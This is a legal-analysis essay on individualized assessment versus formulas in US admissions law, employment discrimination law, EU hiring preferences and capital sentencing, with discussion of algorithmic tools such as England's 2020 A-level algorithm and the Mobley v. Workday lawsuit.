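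Justice Anthony Kennedy focused on the end of the admissions season. Grades and scores settled 80 to 85 percent of the places, and he thought race probably decided the outcome for many minority applicants competing for the rest. During this stage, officers consulted daily reports on the racial composition of the class, which would have let them give race more or less weight to reach a target.

The majority rejected the charge that the school used a quota. Admissions officers had testified without contradiction that the reports never changed how much weight they gave to race. The minority share of each entering class also ranged from 13.5 to 20.1 percent between 1993 and 1998, which the majority considered too wide for a fixed quota. Kennedy replied that the range in the last four of those years was only 13.5 to 13.8 percent. Rehnquist made the better point, that offers are better evidence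 of the school's aims because it cannot control who accepts them.

The majority conceded more on hidden weights. It accepted that race might be decisive for some applicants, as it might under any plan that uses race as one factor among many. The remaining distinction is that the weight given to race can vary between applicants. Suppose law school readers in effect add 0, 5, 15, 30 and 50 points to the files of five minority applicants, depending on what else is in each file. The average is 20. An outsider who fitted a formula to the decisions, as researchers have done with the Harris County magistrates, might find the same average weight that Michigan printed on its worksheet, even though the two systems would treat the five people differently.

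That difference is real, and *Grutter* protected it. But an outsider cannot easily tell whether the reader who added 50 points saw something in the file or just felt generous, whereas anyone could check the worksheet. Souter's objection is therefore strongest as an argument about accountability, and it does not show that the two methods are the same.

Justice Antonin Scalia predicted that the split decisions would lead to years of lawsuits over whether an admissions program really evaluated each applicant as an individual. The majority expected that racial preferences would be unnecessary in 25 years.

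### What the 2023 decision ended and what it kept

The Supreme Court ended race-conscious university admissions in 2023, 20 years after upholding them in *Grutter v. Bollinger*. Students for Fair Admissions, a group that opposes such admissions, had sued Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Harvard's system descended from the plan that Justice Powell had admired in *Bakke* (1978), though it also used numerical scores. *Supreme Court Decides Students for Fair Admissions* (2023), by the law firm Faegre Drinker, describes how a first reader scored each applicant in six categories. People then weighed those scores together without a fixed formula.

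In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Court held both programmes unlawful. Stanford Law School's *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard FAQ* (2023) quotes its finding that the universities' goals were not "sufficiently coherent" for strict scrutiny, since courts could not measure whether a university had achieved them. Chief Justice John Roberts also held that the programmes stereotyped applicants, by assuming that a student brings something to a campus merely because of her race, and that they used race against rejected applicants. A programme that gives weight to race itself is no longer lawful just because admissions officers read each file carefully.

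The decision also changed what the justices meant by treating someone as an individual. For O'Connor, race was one of the facts about an applicant that a fair reader might weigh. Roberts instead contrasted race with individuality, writing that a university must treat a student on the basis of "experiences as an individual—not on the basis of race" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Holds That Considering Race in College Admissions Violates the Equal Protection Clause*).

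According to The Harvard Crimson, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that "nothing prohibits universities from considering an applicant's discussion of how race affected" her life, so long as the university ties it to a quality of character or an ability she would bring. A student who overcame discrimination may receive credit for her courage and determination, but a student of the same race who wrote about chess would not receive that credit. Roberts also warned universities not to use essays to rebuild the system the Court had just struck down.

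Lawyers disagree about how far the decision reaches. The Wisconsin Legislature's *Developments in Constitutional Law* says it effectively, though not expressly, overturned the earlier cases. *Affirmative Action After SFFA* stresses that the holding formally covers only the two defendants' admissions policies. Calleros, in *Admissions and Access to Higher Education After SFFA v. Harvard*, worries that universities will overreact and ignore qualities of character merely because an applicant developed them through experiences connected with race.

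Harvard responded by replacing an optional long essay with five required short answers, including questions about how applicants would contribute to a diverse student body. Whether this is the individual assessment that Roberts allowed or the camouflage that Ginsburg predicted depends on what admissions readers reward in the answers. Outsiders cannot see that, just as they could not see the law school's weights.

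### What Gratz implies for a trained model

Michigan's worksheet was simple enough to fill in by hand. Suppose that before 2023 a university had replaced it with a model trained on past admissions decisions, with minority status among the inputs. Let s(x, 1) be the score of a minority applicant whose file is otherwise x, and s(x, 0) the score of a non-minority applicant with the same file. On the worksheet,

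s(x, 1) − s(x, 0) = 20 for every x.

In a random forest, the method used for the coffeehouse chain, the difference depends on x. It might be 3 points for the physician's child and 30 for B.

Such a model would avoid the complaint that the college gave every minority applicant the same bonus after checking only group membership. It would also be easier to establish whether race was decisive than it was in either Michigan case, because the university could run every file through the model twice, switching only minority status, and count how many outcomes changed. If nearly every qualified minority applicant was admitted only because of that status, the model would fail for the same reason as the worksheet.

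O'Connor's separate opinion in *Gratz* would be harder to satisfy. She objected to "automatic, predetermined point allocations", and a trained model's allocations are just as predetermined, though too numerous to list. The model also could not reward kinds of talent that its inputs don't record.

In Harvard's example, the committee's choice between A and B depends on whom it has already admitted, but a model that scores one file at a time gives A the same score whether the class contains two students like her or two hundred. Designers could make the composition of the class an input, but that would automate what Kennedy feared the law school's officers were doing with their daily reports.

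A model that varies the weight of race from one applicant to the next would be a considerable improvement on Michigan's 20 points if the problem was their uniformity, but it would have the same defect if the problem was that the university had set their value before anyone opened the file. The *Gratz* majority relied mainly on the points' uniformity and decisiveness, but *Grutter* required a "nonmechanical" use of race, and a court applying both would probably have rejected the model. Sending a few borderline files to a human committee would not have saved it, since Michigan did that and the Court still struck down its system.

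An admissions model that takes race as an input would now be unlawful, however it weighs race. Whether a model that reads essays is lawful is still an open question. If it is trained on past readers' scores, it could learn to reward any mention of race, although the law allows credit only for what the applicant's story shows about her. A university could test for this by changing only the race mentioned in an essay and checking whether the score changes.

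### The A-level algorithm of 2020

In 2020, England tried assessing a whole year group mechanically, without classifying anyone by race. Because of the pandemic, the government had cancelled A-levels, the school-leaving exams that most university offers depend on. Teachers instead submitted the grade they thought each pupil would have achieved and ranked the pupils in each subject from strongest to weakest.

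The exams regulator, Ofqual, expected teachers to grade generously, so for larger classes its algorithm used their rankings of pupils instead of their grades. It took the school's results in the subject over the previous three years, adjusted them for differences in earlier exam results between that year's pupils and their predecessors, and assigned the resulting grades in rank order.

Suppose a school has 20 chemistry pupils and its adjusted record allows one A*, two As, five Bs, seven Cs and five Ds. The teachers think the best six pupils all deserve an A or better. The pupil ranked fourth gets a B, however good her work, because too few earlier pupils at her school did well. She might have got an A with the same work and rank at a school with a stronger record. Her teachers took part in the procedure but had no authority over the result, like a recruiter whose rating is only one item in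 a formula.

Ofqual published the results on 13 August. The algorithm had lowered about 39 percent of the teachers' grades. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades because they had too few past results to be reliable, and this helped fee-paying schools, which have more such classes. Pupils protested that the system had marked them down for their schools' history, and some prepared legal challenges. On 17 August, before any court had ruled on the scheme, Ofqual gave way to public pressure and let each pupil keep the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one.

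After the reversal, more than a third of grades were an A or A*, compared with about a quarter the year before, so Ofqual had been right to expect teachers to be generous. An algorithm can keep the national distribution of grades steady and still be wrong about a great many pupils. Relying on their teachers corrected some of those errors but added others. Williams, in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, calls the algorithm "a problematic response to a problem raised by the pandemic", but does not conclude that public bodies should give up such systems, since officials also act on hunches and decide inconsistently.

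### AI readers

Some American universities have since begun using AI in reading application essays, the part of admissions that the Court treated as the opposite of a formula. Virginia Tech, a public university, announced in 2025 that an AI model would help score applicants' short essays, each of which had previously been scored by two people. For students hoping to enter in 2026, one person and the model each score an essay on a 12-point scale, and a second person reads it if the scores differ by more than two points. The university said that people would continue to make the admissions decisions.

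Michigan's committee saw only flagged files, whereas at Virginia Tech a person scores every essay. The model is meant to catch errors by a tired or erratic reader, and it may do that well. It is less likely to flag an unusual essay that the first reader undervalued, because it was trained on earlier readers' scores and reproduces the tastes they shared, including any that favour wealthy applicants. A second human reader might have the same tastes, but could also see merit in something that the first reader missed and the earlier scores did not reward.

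At the California Institute of Technology, applicants who submit a research project discuss it on video with an AI interviewer, and faculty members then review the recording. The interview gives the faculty more information about the applicant, which they evaluate themselves. Universities have been largely free to choose how they use AI in admissions, and even California, which regulates automated decisions more closely than most states, exempts some admissions tools from its rules.

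## Employment: judging the person and not the group average

University admissions law long allowed race to be considered under certain conditions, but employment law mostly starts from a prohibition. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

Workers can bring two kinds of claim under Title VII. In a disparate-treatment claim, a worker argues that the employer treated her differently because of, for example, her sex. In a disparate-impact claim, she argues that a neutral practice screens out a disproportionate share of a protected group. The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", wording that Congress added in 1991. The Supreme Court has held that disparate-impact claims also protect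 individuals, even though they compare groups.

### Why an accurate average was no defence in Manhart

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power paid the same monthly pension to retired men and women with the same salary and service. Women live longer on average, so their pensions cost more, and the department made female employees contribute 14.84 percent more than comparable men. If a man contributed $100 a month, a woman in the same job contributed $114.84, or about $5,300 more over 30 years.

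In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the department could not require larger pension contributions from women than from men, even though both sides agreed that women as a class live longer. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that Title VII protects individuals, and that many of the department's female employees would not live as long as the average man. Those women took home less pay while they worked and would get nothing for it in retirement. "Even a true generalization about the class", he wrote, does not justify disqualifying an individual whom it does not fit. The Court's later language about individuals in *Miller v. Johnson* comes from this opinion.

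The department argued that the charge depended on longevity, not sex. Stevens replied that sex was the only factor the department had used to predict longevity, although many others affect it. The department also objected that equal contributions would make men subsidize women. Stevens answered that insurance always makes better risks subsidize worse ones. Unmarried workers, for instance, help pay for the pensions of married ones.

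The ruling did not make the plan consider more facts about each employee. Stevens conceded that the department could not know, while it was collecting contributions, which women would die early. The obvious lawful alternative, a single rate for everyone, uses less information about each employee than the old plan did. Chief Justice Warren Burger argued in dissent that sex was the one constant factor the department could measure, and that it already reflected all the other reasons, known and unknown, why women outlive men. That is a reasonable argument about accuracy, but the case did not turn on accuracy. Stevens pointed out that actuaries could also find differences in life expectancy between races, and that nobody could read Title VII as permitting lower take-home pay for one race on that ground.

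So an American employer cannot defend a hiring model that takes sex as an input by showing that sex makes the scores more accurate. But *Manhart* would not help the woman whom the coffeehouse chain turned down, even if she had applied in the United States. Her answers to a personality test are not a protected characteristic, and Title VII lets employers generalize from unprotected characteristics unless doing so has a disparate impact.

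### Teal and the individual behind the group figures

*Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) concerned four black employees, including Winnie Teal, who had been working provisionally as welfare supervisors for the state of Connecticut. To keep the posts they had to pass a written test, and they failed. The state then promoted people from the list of those who had passed, in a way that favoured black candidates:

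| | Black candidates | White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 |
| Passed | 26 (54.2 percent) | 206 (79.5 percent) |
| Promoted | 11 (22.9 percent) | 35 (13.5 percent) |

On Connecticut's promotion test, the black pass rate was 68 percent of the white rate. The federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, issued in 1978, treat a ratio below 80 percent as a sign of disparate impact. Connecticut defended itself by citing the "bottom line", the overall promotion results, in which black candidates had done better than white ones. The Supreme Court rejected that defence by five votes to four. Justice William Brennan wrote that Title VII principally protects the individual employee rather than the minority group as a whole, so the employees who failed could challenge the test even though the state had promoted others of their race.

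Justice Lewis Powell objected in dissent that the majority had confused the two kinds of claim. Teal could show that the test was suspect only by comparing groups, so Powell thought the state should be able to answer with a comparison of groups. He had a point about the logic, because 53 white candidates also failed, and if the test had nothing to do with the job, it treated them just as arbitrarily. The majority's protection of individuals gave them no claim under Title VII, because the test had not excluded a disproportionate share of white candidates.

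Under *Teal*, an employer whose scoring model wrongly screens out older or black applicants cannot excuse this by favouring them at the interview stage. The 1991 amendment requires a plaintiff to identify the particular practice that causes the disparity, unless the parts of the process cannot be analysed separately. Applicants' answers have no separate effects in a random forest, so a plaintiff could plausibly challenge the model's score as one practice. The employer would then have to show that the score predicts something the job requires.

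### Criminal records

Courts have come closer to requiring individual assessment when employers reject people with criminal records. Buck Green, a black man, applied to the Missouri Pacific Railroad for a job as a clerk. *Conviction Records as Barriers to Employment*, a law review comment on his case, reports that he had served a prison term for refusing military induction. The railroad refused to hire anyone convicted of more than a minor traffic offence, which Judge Bright (1975), writing for a federal appeals court, called an absolute policy. The court held that the policy violated Title VII because no business necessity could justify putting every such person "in the permanent ranks of the unemployed". On a second appeal in 1977, the court listed three relevant factors: the nature and gravity of the offence, the time since the offence or sentence, and the nature of the job.

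An employer could write all three factors into a fixed rule, and a later case suggests that this may be enough. Douglas El was 55 and training to drive disabled passengers for SEPTA, Philadelphia's transit authority, when it learned of his 40-year-old murder conviction for a killing in a gang fight when he was 15. SEPTA dismissed him under its policy of never employing anyone convicted of a violent crime as a driver in that service. In *El v. SEPTA* (2007), another federal appeals court required such a policy to distinguish accurately between applicants who pose an unacceptable risk and those who do not. The court accepted that a bright-line rule could do that, and it did not require SEPTA to consider El's life since the killing.

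El lost because SEPTA had expert evidence about reoffending and he had none. The court said the case might have gone to a jury if an expert had testified that after some number of years a former offender is no more likely to offend than anyone else. The court wanted a better estimate of the risk, and a statistical model that accounted for age and time since conviction could provide one.

In its *Enforcement Guidance on the Consideration of Arrest and Conviction Records* (2012), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, described two ways an employer could consistently defend a criminal-record policy. The employer could validate the policy with data connecting past crimes to later conduct at work. Or it could screen applicants by the three factors from Green's case and then offer an individualized assessment to anyone the screen excluded.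 In that assessment, the employer would tell the person that he had been excluded because of a conviction, let him explain why the exclusion should not apply, and consider whether his information justified an exception.

Relevant information included the circumstances of the offence, the person's age at the time, his work record before and since, rehabilitation efforts and references. In one of the EEOC's invented cases, Jamie has worked reliably for five years at a firm that shreds confidential documents. A new owner dismisses him under a rule against recent convictions for theft or fraud, because he was convicted of exaggerating the cost of home repairs on an insurance claim. The owner refuses to consider appraisals that praise Jamie's honesty. If the rule has a disparate impact, it is unlawful, because the evidence about Jamie contradicts the inference from his conviction. The rejected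 job applicant's reference letter similarly contradicts the inference from her answers.

In another of the EEOC's examples, a community centre lets Isaac, who committed credit card fraud 18 months earlier, explain himself and still refuses him a job that involves taking card payments. The EEOC finds nothing wrong with that. Applicants could expect to be heard, but the employer did not necessarily have to make an exception for them. The EEOC also accepted that a narrow enough screen might be lawful without any individual assessment.

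The EEOC could not make this guidance binding, because Congress has not given it the power to issue substantive rules under Title VII. Texas, which barred people with felony convictions from many public jobs, sued over the guidance. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that the guidance was in effect a binding rule that the EEOC had no authority to issue, and forbade the agency to treat it as binding. On 28 October 2026 the EEOC voted to rescind the guidance with immediate effect. It did not restore the older policies, and it said that employers need not abandon lawful practices they had adopted in response to the guidance. The decisions in *Green* and *El* still stand, and some states go further than the EEOC did. California, for example, requires most employers to make an individualized assessment before they reject someone over a conviction.

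### The direct threat test

Under the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA), an employer may reject someone who would pose a "direct threat", meaning a significant risk to health or safety that no reasonable accommodation can eliminate. EEOC regulations require the employer to base that finding on an individualized assessment of the person's present ability to do the job safely, using current medical knowledge or the best available objective evidence. The employer must consider how long the risk would last, how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how soon it could happen.

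The test grew out of *School Board of Nassau County v. Arline* (1987), which the Supreme Court decided under an earlier disability statute. A Florida school board had dismissed Gene Arline, a teacher, after repeated relapses of tuberculosis. The Supreme Court sent the case back because the lower court had made no findings about how infectious she was. That court then found that she had posed no threat to her pupils.

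Under the ADA, an employer may not simply write a better rule about tuberculosis, as SEPTA could have done about convictions. The assessment still uses statistics, since a doctor who estimates how likely a teacher is to infect a pupil draws on other patients at the same stage of the disease. But the law requires the doctor to start from the teacher's current condition, not the name of her illness.

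The ADA also lets an individual challenge a test without proving a disparity between groups, because it applies to any selection criterion that screens out "an individual with a disability". The Mexican platform's test includes a total score for emotional control. If an anxiety disorder lowered an American applicant's score so much that she did not get an interview, she could sue over her own rejection, and the employer would have to show that the criterion was job-related.

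### Federal enforcement since April 2025

Title VII gives workers no similar shortcut, and federal agencies have stopped supporting many of the group comparisons that workers rely on. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), an annual guide by a law firm that represents employers, Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, requires the EEOC to stop enforcing Title VII through disparate-impact claims and to drop lawsuits based on them. The EEOC had named AI in hiring as a priority, but the firm thinks the order makes it hard to investigate technology that discriminates without anyone intending it.

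In June 2026 the Justice Department issued a legal opinion concluding that the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the 80 percent test, are inconsistent with Title VII. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that the opinion treats employers' selection procedures as "presumptively job-related". This presumption is hard to reconcile with the 1991 amendment, which requires the employer to prove that a procedure is job-related once a worker has shown a disparity. Former agency leaders objected that the department had relied heavily on a concurring opinion by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined.

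The federal government's personnel office removed the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring rules on 31 July (NT Lakis, *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*). The EEOC plans to withdraw them too. The government's regulatory agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. In July the EEOC also voted to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers list their workers by race and sex. It had used those reports to guide its enforcement (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*).

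Ward & Berry's *What Should Employers Make of the EEOC's Recent Moves on Affirmative Action?*, which covers the EEOC's withdrawal of a separate set of guidelines, describes "a broader shift toward individualized, rather than group-based, treatment". In the *Teal* majority opinion, Brennan treated the two as compatible, because an individual could use a comparison of groups to show that a test had unfairly excluded her. The executive branch cannot repeal Title VII's disparate-impact provision, and workers can still sue under it themselves. But a rejected applicant rarely knows how anyone else scored, and without an agency to investigate she may never find out.

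### Discretion as a suspect practice

Requirements such as individualized assessment of criminal records give more discretion to whoever considers the evidence. The Supreme Court has recognized that this discretion can also lead to discrimination. Clara Watson, a black bank teller in Texas, applied for four promotions at the Fort Worth Bank and Trust and lost each one to a white candidate. The bank had no formal criteria and left the choice to supervisors, all of them white, who knew the candidates and the jobs.

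In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank and Trust* (1988), the Court held that workers may bring disparate-impact claims against subjective or discretionary decisions as well as tests. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned that unconscious stereotypes can affect a supervisor who does not intend to discriminate. She also reasoned that exempting subjective decisions would make the law easy to evade, because an employer could keep a discriminatory test, add an interview and call the whole process subjective. By the same reasoning, an employer remains answerable for the combined result when a recruiter looks over a model's scores.

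It is harder to show what a discretionary system does than what a test does, because a test has a pass mark and pass rates, whereas a supervisor may have weighed the same quality differently for each candidate. O'Connor added, in a part of her opinion that only three other justices joined, that plaintiffs must isolate the specific practice responsible for a disparity and that employers need not defend their judgments with formal validation studies.

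The difficulty grows with the number of supervisors. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011), female employees tried to sue Wal-Mart on behalf of about 1.5 million women. The company let local managers at some 3,400 stores make most decisions on pay and promotion. Women held about 70 percent of its hourly jobs but only a third of its management jobs. To sue as a class, the plaintiffs needed a common question whose answer would settle an issue for all the women at once.

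The Court found no such question, by five votes to four. Scalia wrote that leaving decisions to local managers was the opposite of a uniform practice. Without some "glue" holding the reasons for millions of decisions together, he reasoned, no single answer could explain why each woman had lost out. The plaintiffs' expert said that Wal-Mart's culture made it vulnerable to bias, but he could not say whether stereotypes affected 0.5 percent of its decisions or 95 percent. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, arguing that the policy of unguided discretion was itself the common practice, as *Watson* allowed.

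Biased discretion remained unlawful after *Dukes*, and each woman could still sue over her own treatment. But few people can afford to sue over one missed promotion, or to obtain the figures that would reveal a pattern. Decisions also become harder to challenge together as an employer spreads them among more managers who judge each person individually.

### Mobley v. Workday

A screening system used for thousands of jobs could supply the common link between employment decisions that was missing in *Dukes*. Derek Mobley, a black, disabled man in his 40s, says that employers repeatedly rejected him when he applied through software made by Workday, a human resources company. In February 2023 he sued Workday in a federal court in California, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that he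 does not claim Workday was his prospective employer. Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead in 2024 on the theory that Workday acted as an agent for employers that had delegated screening to it.

On 16 May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a nationwide collective action under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. She described the unified policy they were challenging as the use of Workday's AI system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The women who sued Wal-Mart had failed to show a common practice of this kind. But the standard at that stage is low, and Lin did not decide whether the system had discriminated.

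Workday then argued that the age statute lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts had taken that view. Lin refused to dismiss the claim in March 2026. In September, the plaintiffs asked her to also certify classes for the other kinds of alleged discrimination, which requires them to meet the test in *Dukes*.

The main dispute is now over those classes. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed them and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's arguments from the court filings. The company says that the case concerns three features that two companies made from different data, that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them, and that recruiters at each employer make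 the decisions. Much as Wal-Mart did, it argues that there was no single practice.

Workday also says that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Most applications end in one of those two ways, so the similarity is weak evidence that the software had no effect. A more serious problem for the plaintiffs is that the data they obtained from Workday contains no ages, and their expert did not analyse age. Mobley has a more plausible common practice than *Dukes*, where the women could not tie the disparity in their figures to one practice. At least for age, though, Mobley has no figures yet to show that the practice caused a disparity.

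Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she lets the groups stand, a court could examine the software once for everyone it scored. If she accepts that each employer's use was different, vendors will have a reason to offer customers more settings and to leave the last step to a recruiter, even if the recruiter reads only the score. Under *Watson* a rejected applicant could still challenge the combination of software and recruiter, but probably only one employer at a time.

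### Preferences in EU law

European courts have also used individual assessment to limit hiring preferences, as the US Supreme Court did in university admissions. The German state of Bremen gave women automatic priority over equally qualified men in parts of its public service where women held fewer than half the posts. Under this rule, Eckhard Kalanke lost a promotion in the city's parks department to an equally qualified woman. In *Kalanke v. Freie Hansestadt Bremen* (1995), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a guarantee of "absolute and unconditional priority" went beyond promoting equal opportunities and conflicted with EU law on equal treatment.

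Two years later, in *Marschall v. Land Nordrhein-Westfalen* (1997), the same court accepted a rule from another German state that differed in one clause. It gave priority to equally qualified women unless reasons specific to an individual man tilted the balance in his favour. The court required the state to guarantee every equally qualified man an objective assessment of all the criteria specific to the candidates, and to set the preference aside if those criteria favoured him. A points table that gave women a fixed bonus could not meet that condition, just as Michigan's could not when it added 20 points for race.

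The court had noted that employers tend to promote men over equally qualified women because of stereotypes about women's role in the home, so it also barred the assessment from using criteria that would themselves discriminate against women. A manager who broke a tie in favour of a man because he was his family's main breadwinner would be considering a fact about him as an individual, but using that fact could bring back the disparity the preference was meant to correct.

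## Sentencing: the individual offender against consistency between offenders

Employment lawyers distrust discretion because a supervisor can use it to discriminate. Judges and juries have had far more discretion in sentencing, and American courts have tried both to limit it and to protect it. These aims conflict most directly in death-penalty cases. The US Supreme Court has read the Eighth Amendment's ban on "cruel and unusual punishments" to mean that states may not let juries impose death arbitrarily, but also that a jury must be free to spare a defendant because of anything in his life or his crime.

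### Furman, Woodson and Lockett

In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the Supreme Court set aside three death sentences from Georgia and Texas, where the law left the penalty entirely to the jury. A Texas jury could punish rape with death, life imprisonment or any term from five years up. Five justices voted to overturn the sentences, each for his own reasons. Justice Potter Stewart objected that many people convicted of rape and murder in 1967 and 1968 had done things just as bad, yet only a "capriciously selected random handful" received death. He compared receiving a death sentence to being struck by lightning. He put aside the suspicion that race explained the selection, because nobody had proved it, and objected to the unexplained variation itself.

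North Carolina responded by taking the choice away from juries, with a 1974 law that made death the sentence for everyone convicted of first-degree murder. *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), which tested that law, arose from the robbery of a convenience store. According to the prosecution, Luby Waxton shot the cashier dead and Leonard Tucker carried out the money. James Woodson waited in the car as a lookout and said that Waxton had forced him to come. Prosecutors let Tucker plead guilty to lesser charges, and he received 20 to 30 years. Woodson refused to plead guilty, and the statute required the same death sentence for him as for Waxton.

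The Court struck down the law by five votes to four. Stewart, writing for himself and two others, said that the law treated offenders "as members of a faceless, undifferentiated mass". He held that in capital cases the sentencer must consider the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the crime. For prison terms, he regarded individualized sentencing as "simply enlightened policy rather than a constitutional imperative".

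Stewart also doubted that mandatory sentences would be consistent. American juries had long refused to convict some plainly guilty defendants when conviction carried a mandatory death sentence, and a North Carolina commission reported in 1949 that this happened "quite frequently". Mandatory sentences therefore moved some of the variation from the penalty to the verdict, where no court could review it.

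Ohio required death for certain murders unless one of three listed exceptions applied: the victim had helped to bring about the offence, the offender had acted under duress or strong provocation, or the crime was mainly the product of mental illness or deficiency. Sandra Lockett had waited in a car while her accomplices robbed a pawnshop and one of them shot the owner. Her minor role and her age, 21, were not among the exceptions. In *Lockett v. Ohio* (1978), the US Supreme Court overturned her sentence, and four justices held that a sentencer must be able to consider "any aspect of a defendant's character or record" as a reason for mercy.

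Jurors must also be able to act on the evidence they hear. Texas asked its capital juries three questions and required a death sentence if they answered yes to all of them. Johnny Penry's jury heard that he was intellectually disabled and had been abused as a child, but none of the questions gave jurors a way to spare him for those reasons. In *Penry v. Lynaugh* (1989), the Court held that his sentence was unconstitutional. Capital law therefore requires individualized consideration in all three senses, since jurors must hear the mitigating facts, be free to decide how much those facts count, and have the power to act on them.

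### Blackmun and Scalia on the conflict

Justice Harry Blackmun dissented in *Furman* and then spent two decades helping to write rules for the death penalty. In *Callins v. Collins* (February 1994), the Court refused to hear the appeal of Bruce Callins, whom Texas was about to execute for shooting a man in a tavern. Blackmun dissented, writing that he would no longer "tinker with the machinery of death". He argued that "a step toward consistency is a step away from fairness", and that consistency could not be reconciled with fairness to the individual in capital cases.

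The usual answer to this conflict is for legislators to use objective criteria to narrow the group of murderers who may face execution, and then for jurors to be free to show mercy within that group. Blackmun replied that this only reduces the number of people exposed to arbitrary sentencing. His main example was Warren McCleskey, a black man on death row in Georgia. McCleskey's lawyers had presented a study of the state's sentencing that took account of some 230 non-racial factors and indicated that the jury would more likely than not have spared him if his victim had been black. The Court upheld his sentence in 1987, partly because the majority could not imagine guidelines that would make juries predictable without sacrificing the discretion that humane sentencing needs. Blackmun came to agree with the majority about this trade-off, and he concluded that the state could not administer the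 death penalty constitutionally.

Justice Antonin Scalia agreed that the two demands were incompatible but drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote in *Callins* that the Fifth Amendment plainly contemplates capital punishment, so if two judge-made rules together forbid it, at least one of them "must be wrong". He had already rejected one of them in *Walton v. Arizona* (1990), declaring that he would never again vote to overturn a death sentence on the ground that the law had restricted the sentencer's freedom to show mercy.

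How sharp the conflict is depends on how much juries differ. Suppose that a jury would spare a murderer with a certain history of childhood abuse with probability p. Two such offenders with the same crime and the same history then receive different sentences with probability

2p(1 − p),

which is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.18 when p is 0.9. A rule that fixes the effect of childhood abuse makes p either 0 or 1 and removes the difference, but *Callins* came after two decades of decisions that forbade states to stop juries from showing mercy in this way. Juries that agreed more would also remove it, and no rule would be necessary.

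Scalia's solution would not make sentencing consistent either. If Stewart's history is right, some juries would acquit guilty defendants to save them from a mandatory death sentence. Prosecutors would also still choose whom to charge and with what, as they did when they accepted Tucker's plea and refused Waxton's offer to plead guilty. The Court has followed neither justice and still requires both consistency and individualized consideration.

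### IQ scores and the line at 70

The Court itself drew one firm line in *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), holding that states may not execute people with an intellectual disability, but it left the states to work out how to identify such people. Florida's courts would not consider other evidence of disability unless a prisoner had an IQ score of 70 or less. Freddie Hall had seven admissible scores between 71 and 80.

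An IQ score is an estimate with a known margin of error. Testers calculate the standard error of measurement as

SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability),

where SD is the spread of scores in the population, usually 15 points, and reliability is a number between 0 and 1 for how closely repeated measurements agree. A reliability of 0.97 gives a standard error of about 2.6 points, or a 95 percent range of about 5 points either side. Someone whose true score is 68 would then score 71 or more about one time in six, and in Florida that result would have ended his claim.

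In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Court rejected the cut-off. It faulted Florida for treating the score as final when experts would look at other evidence, and for ignoring the test's imprecision. "Intellectual disability is a condition, not a number", it said. Florida could still use 70, but if a prisoner's score was within the test's margin of error of 70, the state had to let him show how he had coped with life.

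Most prisoners who raise the issue seriously have taken more than one test, and *Hall* did not settle what a court should do with several scores. Joseph Smith, whom Alabama sentenced to death for a 1997 murder, had five: 75 and 74 at school, 72 before his sentencing, and 74 and 78 on later tests given by the two sides' experts. In *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), Alabama told the Supreme Court that a judge should combine such scores, and suggested five methods without insisting on any one. The methods give the following results for Smith.

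| Method | Result for Smith |
|---|---|
| Median | 74 |
| Average | 74.6 |
| Highest score | 78 |
| Overlap of the three reported error ranges | 72 to 75 |
| Composite, if the tests correlate at 0.85 | about 73 |

The composite measures how unusual the whole set of scores is, and it is lower than the average because few people score so far below 100 five times in a row. No method yields 70 or less, so Smith would lose under any of them if the scores alone decided the case. The federal trial judge found the scores too close to the line to settle the question and turned to school records, testimony from Smith's family and the disagreeing experts. She concluded, in what she called a "close case", that Smith was intellectually disabled. A federal appeals court affirmed, explaining that it had used a "holistic approach" to the evidence and had not relied on one low score.

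The Supreme Court agreed to decide whether and how courts may consider the cumulative effect of several scores. It heard the case but dismissed it on 21 May 2026, in a single sentence, as "improvidently granted", so the lower courts' decision stands and Alabama cannot execute Smith. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, explained that Alabama had never asked the lower courts to combine the scores by any formula. None of the experts, including the state's own, had used one. She also saw little demand for a rule, citing only 43 cases in the 12 years since *Hall* in which courts had weighed several scores.

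Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts among others. According to The Washington Times (2026), he wrote that the Court had shied away from providing "workable rules" and left lower courts "unmoored". He warned that a prisoner's life would depend on which expert a judge found more credible. This is the complaint of *Furman* in a new setting, and it has some force. But the five methods show that even with a formula, someone would have to choose, between 73 and 78 in Smith's case, before considering any prisoner's history. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the Court has still not resolved whether and how states may consider several scores.

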